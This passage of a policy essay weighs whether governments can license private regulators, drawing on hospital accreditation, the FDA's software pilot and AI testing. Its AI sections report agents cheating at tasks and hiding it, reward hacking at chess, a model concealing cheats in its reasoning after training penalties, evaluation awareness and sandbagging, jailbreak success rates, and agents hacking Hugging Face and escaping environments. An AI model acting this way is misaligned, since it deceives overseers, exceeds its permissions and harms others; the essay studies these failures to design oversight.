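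In a pilot in 2018 and 2019, the process disparity rate averaged 10% across 11 hospital inspections, while the miss rate from re-surveys in the same period was over 40%. CMS warns that 11 inspections are too few for a firm estimate, but accreditors will probably look better under the new process measure even if their work stays the same.

CMS had sensible reasons for the change. A hospital's condition can change within 60 days, a second full inspection disrupts its work, and few inspectors are available. Watching an inspection can also show why accreditors miss problems, while a second inspection would show only that they had missed them. Observers saw some accreditors accept a hospital's verbal assurances without checking them, or stick to a fixed timetable when a problem needed more investigation.

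But inspectors may be more careful when a government official is watching. GAO raised this problem in 2004 about a pilot run by the Joint Commission itself, in which observers accompanied its surveyors. CMS initially worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections, but found that they generally didn't. An ordinary team could still work harder than usual under observation. CMS wants these visits to be unannounced, but says it may have to relax this because the two teams are so hard to coordinate.

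The new rules also push accreditors towards the same methods, as the fourth step of the collapse argument predicts. Accreditors may still set stricter standards, but they must include Medicare's wording in them, use inspection procedures comparable to those of state agencies, and put their inspectors through CMS's training. In a memo to state agencies and accreditors, CMS (2026) justifies these requirements on the grounds that different standards and methods had produced inconsistent findings. An accreditor with a better method would have to show that it was comparable to the government's, and CMS will no longer run the re-surveys that could show that the accreditor's method finds more problems.

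### Whether patients fared better

Officials could also judge accreditors by what happens to patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam et al., 2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies inspected, using Medicare records for 4.2 million patients treated for common medical and surgical conditions.

Among medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that Lam and colleagues did not consider statistically significant. The readmission rate for medical patients was slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% compared with 23.2%), and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Death and readmission rates after surgery were about the same in both groups. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals.

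The results suggest that private accreditors protected patients about as well as state agencies did. A supporter of regulatory markets could reasonably count that as a success if private inspection is cheaper or relieves overstretched agencies. However, the state-inspected hospitals were more often small and rural, and statistical adjustments may not remove all the differences between the two groups' patients. The results also can't show whether accreditation is better than no inspection, because every hospital in this comparison had some kind of inspector, whereas the workplace safety studies compared certified sites with uncertified ones.

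Lam and colleagues also compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitors and found no significant differences in deaths or readmissions. This is evidence against both the idea that one accreditor was dangerously lenient and the idea that hospitals benefit from choosing the most prestigious one. The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of competition, because competition could have raised or lowered every accreditor's standards together.

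*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether inspections change how hospitals behave. It compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of a surprise Joint Commission visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Hospitals do not choose the week, so the two groups should be similar, and they were.

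Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the difference was 0.38 points.

The researchers could not identify the cause, because measures such as infections and other safety problems did not clearly change. Staff may simply have been more attentive. The Danish trial of surprise visits found no clear effect, but it compared inspectors' ratings rather than deaths. If the American result is right, hospitals can provide slightly safer care than they usually do, and they do so for about a week while inspectors are present. This favours frequent inspections, but it also means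 that inspectors see slightly better care than patients normally get.

Both studies used Medicare's own data, so CMS could have tried to compare accreditors by patient outcomes. For example, an accreditor might have 115 hospitals, each with 1,000 Medicare admissions a year and a death rate of around 10%. If hospitals' true death rates typically differed from the average by 1.5 percentage points, chance would move the accreditor's overall rate by about 0.17 points, so officials would usually notice if its hospitals were half a point worse than average. It would be harder to separate the accreditor's influence from differences in patients, staffing and money.

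CMS has not made an accreditor's recognition depend on any such comparison. Even the "outcome disparity rate" in its 2024 proposal referred to inspection results, not patient outcomes. As with California's SB 813, officials relied on methods and staff even though they could count the harm.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software developers

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time. Developers may update their software every few weeks, so in 2017 the agency proposed to assess each developer first and spend less time on each product. More than 100 companies applied to join its Software Precertification Pilot, and it chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Fitbit, Roche, Johnson & Johnson, and smaller organisations such as Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software.

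The FDA planned to judge whether each company showed "organisational excellence" in five areas: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A precertified company could sell some lower-risk software without prior review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In exchange, it would monitor how its software worked in practice, how people used it and how it affected their health. The FDA would use these data to check whether the company should remain precertified.

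Hadfield and Clark describe a similar sequence for red-teaming firms, in which a licence depends at first on what applicants can show about themselves and later on their performance. However, the FDA did the assessments itself, so the pilot had no private regulators and provides no evidence about competition between them.

The pilot never reached the stage at which performance data could affect a company's status. Existing law allowed the FDA to try the new approach only on products going through its De Novo process, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Few of the nine companies' products qualified. Taking part was also voluntary, so the agency depended on what the companies were willing to share.

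The FDA also planned to test the shorter review on software it had already evaluated, to see whether staff would reach the same decision with less information. This is a useful check on efficiency, but agreement with the earlier decision would not show that either was right about safety.

Even with complete data, nine companies would have been too few to show whether excellent organisations make safer software. The correlation between the companies' appraisal scores and safety records would have had to be at least 0.67 for a standard test to distinguish it from chance. The FDA had also picked the companies from volunteers, so their scores might not have varied much.

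In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA said it had faced practical difficulties carrying out the approach under its existing legal powers. It concluded that software might benefit from a new form of regulation, which would require Congress to change the law. It did not say that organisational excellence was impossible to assess or real-world performance impossible to measure.

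The pilot is therefore weak evidence for the collapse claim, because it ran into legal obstacles before it could really test measurement. It does suggest that a regulator can start judging a company's organisation long before it can collect results. A law that let an agency license AI verifiers on their staff and methods, and left performance data for later, could leave the agency in the same position. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving the agency the power, from the start, to demand performance data and revoke licences based on them.

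## Evidence from testing AI systems

Medicare could have judged hospital accreditors by patient deaths, but no such count exists for many of the harms people fear from AI. A mixed regime would have to rely on tests of the models. Existing tests are good at distinguishing between models when the bad behaviour is fairly common, but much worse at showing that a model is safe.

### China's refusal thresholds

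China has already set numerical targets for chatbots and other generative AI services. Its national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95% of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones.

According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, providers must meet the standard when they register a service with China's internet regulator. The assessment uses 300 questions from the provider's own bank of prohibited questions. A separate test has 1,000 questions, at least 90% of which must get acceptable answers. The test questions must cover 31 categories of risk.

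A test of this size measures the refusal rate fairly precisely. A model that refuses 93% of such questions overall would pass a random draw of 300 only about one time in ten, and a model that refuses 90% would pass about once in a thousand. The refusal rate is almost an outcome measure when the answer itself is the harm, as with a racist insult or somebody's home address. But when the harm comes much later, as with an attack using a toxin, a refusal is only one of many things that might prevent it.

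Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the standard has reduced harm, or even whether models now refuse more of the requests they should refuse. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation with commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

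The standard applies to AI services, not to private regulators. A government could turn it into a licence condition for regulators by retesting a sample of each regulator's clients and counting how many still pass. The government would need its own test questions, since a provider that writes the test can easily prepare for it.

### Whether tests can tell models apart

The startup Gray Swan keeps its test questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December 2026, publishes the results of 17 safety tests. One measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat at ordinary work.

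*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. The table also draws on a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

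| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful to a licensing authority, and an outside firm measured them without help from a law. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, so the test separates companies to some extent. But Google's models alone range from 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). If a private regulator's licence depended on its clients' cheating rates, the result would depend heavily on how each client's models were counted. If customers used Neon and Flash equally, the average for the two would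 be 35.4%. If 90% of the use were Neon, it would be 13.5%.

Small differences in cheating rates mean little. If each scenario had two variants, each model would have 250 runs, and rates of 0.8% and 1.1% would correspond to two cheats and about three. The uncertainty is larger still because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, as ratings from the same Danish hospital did. Officials could reasonably use such a test to identify a regulator whose clients cheat in half their runs, but not to rank two good regulators.

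Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse are harder to use in this way. In these tests, a single attempt to get a model's help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 96% chance against Neon. Attempts are not independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. Still, Astra's score falls some way short of the "high confidence" that Hadfield and Clark's principle for red-teaming firms would require.

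The result of an attack also depends on the attacker. In one of Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 1,179 of those people (26%) succeeded at least once. Some of the others may have barely tried. But a government that hired a contestant at random for a spot test would probably find nothing wrong with any of the models, even though the contest produced more than 157,000 successful attacks.

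Testers must also agree on what counts as a failure. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess in an evaluation of "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined the model's ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the program in none of five games. If Astra's true rate of using the program were still 50% with the definition, the chance of five games without it would be about 3%.

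A private regulator could argue that the first result came from a badly worded task, and its client's customers could reply that real tasks are often badly worded. Officials would have to decide before the test whether such results count, because a regulator that lost its licence over an ambiguous instruction would probably win an appeal.

Some evidence suggests that how much a model cheats on a test reflects how it behaves on other tasks. *Why do models task game*, which mainly examines the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models that cheat more as agents also tend to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The cause may be a general tendency in the model or the developer's priorities, but the difference hardly matters for a licence, since officials want to know about careless developers too. According to InternetUA,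 Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### A measure that improved as the model got worse

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google accidentally let the penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

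During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions with the characteristics of cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty probably made the model mention it less.

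Suppose the model initially cheated 100 times in a large set of tasks and did not disclose 11 of those cases. With 26% more cheating by the end of training, it would cheat 126 times and not disclose 46, roughly four times as many. This calculation is rough because Google measured these changes in different ways. Anyone who saw only the 61% fall would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

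A private regulator could easily produce the same result without meaning to. If its licence depended on how rarely a monitor found clients' models discussing shortcuts, it would have two ways to improve its score. It could help clients find out why their models cheat, which is slow and may not work, or it could recommend training that penalises whatever the monitor flags, which would improve the score quickly and cheaply. Regulators that recommended this training could charge less, and they might sincerely believe that it worked. Bad incentives would make the problem more common, but it can happen without them, since Google's penalty was an accident.

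*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A government could similarly make it a condition of a private regulator's licence that clients do not train on any measure the licence depends on.

Process auditors could do valuable work by examining a company's training records, which should show whether it trained its model to produce a good score. An auditor can't tell this from the score itself. Google noticed the problem because it had a second measure, the characteristics of the solutions, that could conflict with the first. Officials in Gujarat similarly learned about auditors' honesty from discrepancies between the auditors' readings and the back-checks.

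New tests may also reveal things about a model that a regulator has already approved. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet. A regulator that had approved the model using all the tests available would have done nothing wrong, so its licence can't fairly depend on what later tests find, but it could depend on whether the regulator retests old models when better tests appear.

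### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers usually look for it in what the model writes. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* used an automated rater to judge whether the model knew it was being tested. This method can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Google's training run illustrates that models don't mention everything that affects their behaviour.

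OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. Astra also has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. That figure may be accurate, but officials would have more reason to rely on it if they could compare it with how often Astra cheats when working for real customers.

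Some models behave worse when they detect a test, though one would expect the opposite. Researchers quoted in the newsletter onexerxes found that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions even when it reasons that a situation is contrived, and that this reasoning can make such actions more frequent. Presumably a model is less careful when it reasons that its actions have no real consequences. Officials therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than its score.

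If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a spot test is less likely to detect a lax regulator. Suppose a test would catch laxness half the time if the client's model behaved normally. If the model recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the chance falls to 20%. In the earlier example of a $20 million licence, laxness starts to be profitable at that chance of detection. Running more tests of a kind that the model always recognises would not make detection more likely.

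If a model behaves worse when it is aware of being tested, a careful regulator could lose its licence over something the model would never do for a customer. Such false alarms would also weaken deterrence.

An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to install software to recognise laboratory tests, and investigators could prove that it had. A misleading result from a model may therefore be nobody's fault, in which case punishing the regulator would not deter anything. Officials could reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. They would need access to those records and rules to protect customers' privacy.

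Tests of what a model can do have one advantage over tests of how it chooses to behave, because a model that can't help design a toxin will fail whether or not it recognises the test. But a capable model might do badly on purpose. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Government testers

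The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, have both examined how AI models cheat in tests. A model that finds the answers somewhere instead of working them out looks more capable than it is.

NIST reviewed records of earlier tests and found that agents had solved some tasks using information they would not have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. Staff confirmed each successful case of cheating that an automated search found, but NIST warns that the search may have missed others.

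All five leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to read the full record of each attempt, checked that model against examples of cheating that people had found, and treats its results as minimum estimates.

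This work suggests that governments can employ people who understand AI tests well enough to find serious faults in them, as Hadfield and Clark's scheme requires. It also complicates the use of a fixed numerical target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. An official who held private regulators to a 5% cheating rate for three years might therefore allow more risk each year.

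Government tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. A government that spot-tests capable agents has to contain them as carefully as a developer would.

Both bodies have depended on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. An October article in Lawfare describes a US executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Voluntary access works as long as companies want to cooperate, but a company that expects to fail a spot test has good reason to refuse. A government that wants to use these tests to discipline private regulators would need a legal right to access the models.

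Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced AI. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but private regulators need to know what the government counts as a failure. Otherwise, they can't work out how careful they must be to keep their licences, and investors can't tell which new testing tools are worth funding.

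### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to find out how the test would score them. They did this even though they knew they were being tested.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

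The investigators had planned to visit OpenAI for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. The second visit also gave them time for more experiments, and the third gave them a fuller set of records. An investigator who had accepted the first set of records would have written a less reliable report, so a spot test limited to one visit could miss a lot.

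The inquiry produced 91 pages within four weeks of the first visit, which suggests that outsiders can understand what happens inside an AI company. But it took nearly as long as the 30 days of access in the executive order, and mostly covered a single week of activity. The computing alone cost about as much as AVERI expects an entire basic audit to cost.

Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model they used came from the same family as some of the attackers. A shared blind spot could therefore have affected both the attackers' behaviour and the analysis, though there is no sign that this happened.

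OpenAI also decided what the inquiry could cover, and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own systems, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The last two would be among the most important subjects for a licensing authority, because they show whether a company's controls are adequate. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but the investigators reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted.

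The investigators knew that their report might discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They had no fee at stake, so a private regulator that also depended on the company for a fifth of its income would presumably feel more pressure than they did.

A government could remove some of these limits by paying for the computing and requiring companies to give access. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if companies would not agree. Investigators would still need the company's help to run its unreleased models and understand its records.

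### Which harms the tests can cover

AI harms differ in how well anyone can measure them, so a government could use different parts of a mixed regime for different harms.

| Kind of harm | Examples | What officials can measure | What a licence could depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent and countable** | Car crashes, money laundering, unequal rejection rates in hiring | The harm itself | Results across a regulator's clients, with spot tests to check the data |
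| **Testable by proxy** | Agents that cheat at work, abusive answers, safeguards that fail against common attacks | How often it happens in tests that officials keep private | How well the regulator's findings match a second test, with process audits to rule out training on it |
| **Rare** | A pandemic from an engineered virus, loss of control over AI agents | Warning signs, and weaknesses that skilled attackers find | Staff and methods, with removal for missing a weakness that a careful regulator would have found |
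| **Diffuse** | Disinformation | Little that anyone can trace to one company | Staff and methods |

Frequent harms can be measured directly, so officials can set an outcome target much as Hadfield and Clark intended. Spot tests are still useful because companies and regulators supply much of the data.

For harms that officials can test by proxy, Gray Swan's results suggest that a government could identify the clients of the worst regulators fairly cheaply. Licences could also include something like Gujarat's pay for accuracy. Google's training run shows why the government should combine these measures with process audits, and the evidence on evaluation awareness suggests that it should also check records of ordinary use. Nobody has yet tried this full combination on AI.

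When harms are rare, passing a test is weak evidence of safety, so regulators have to rely more on process audits. These audits can examine more than paperwork. Barrett (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers examined whether the argument held, which is more demanding than checking that a company has written one. But the conclusion applies only to the models covered by the safety case, so a more capable successor would need a new argument.

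Officials might also count warning signs, such as agents leaving the environment they are supposed to stay in. Suppose a developer has ten such escapes a year under a lax regulator and two under a good one. If each regulator has five clients, the lax regulator's clients would have about 50 escapes a year and the good regulator's about 10. Officials could tell the two regulators apart after one year, compared with about sixty years in the earlier example of catastrophes.

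This assumes that preventing escapes also prevents catastrophes, and that companies notice and report them. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A licence that punished regulators for every reported escape would also discourage them from looking for escapes. It would be better to make reporting compulsory and penalise regulators for escapes that somebody else discovers.

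Tests are much less informative about diffuse harms. A tester can measure how readily a model writes false news stories, but the damage depends on who spreads them, who believes them and what people would have read otherwise. Two models with the same score could have very different effects, and officials could not later count the harm to see which regulator had done its job.
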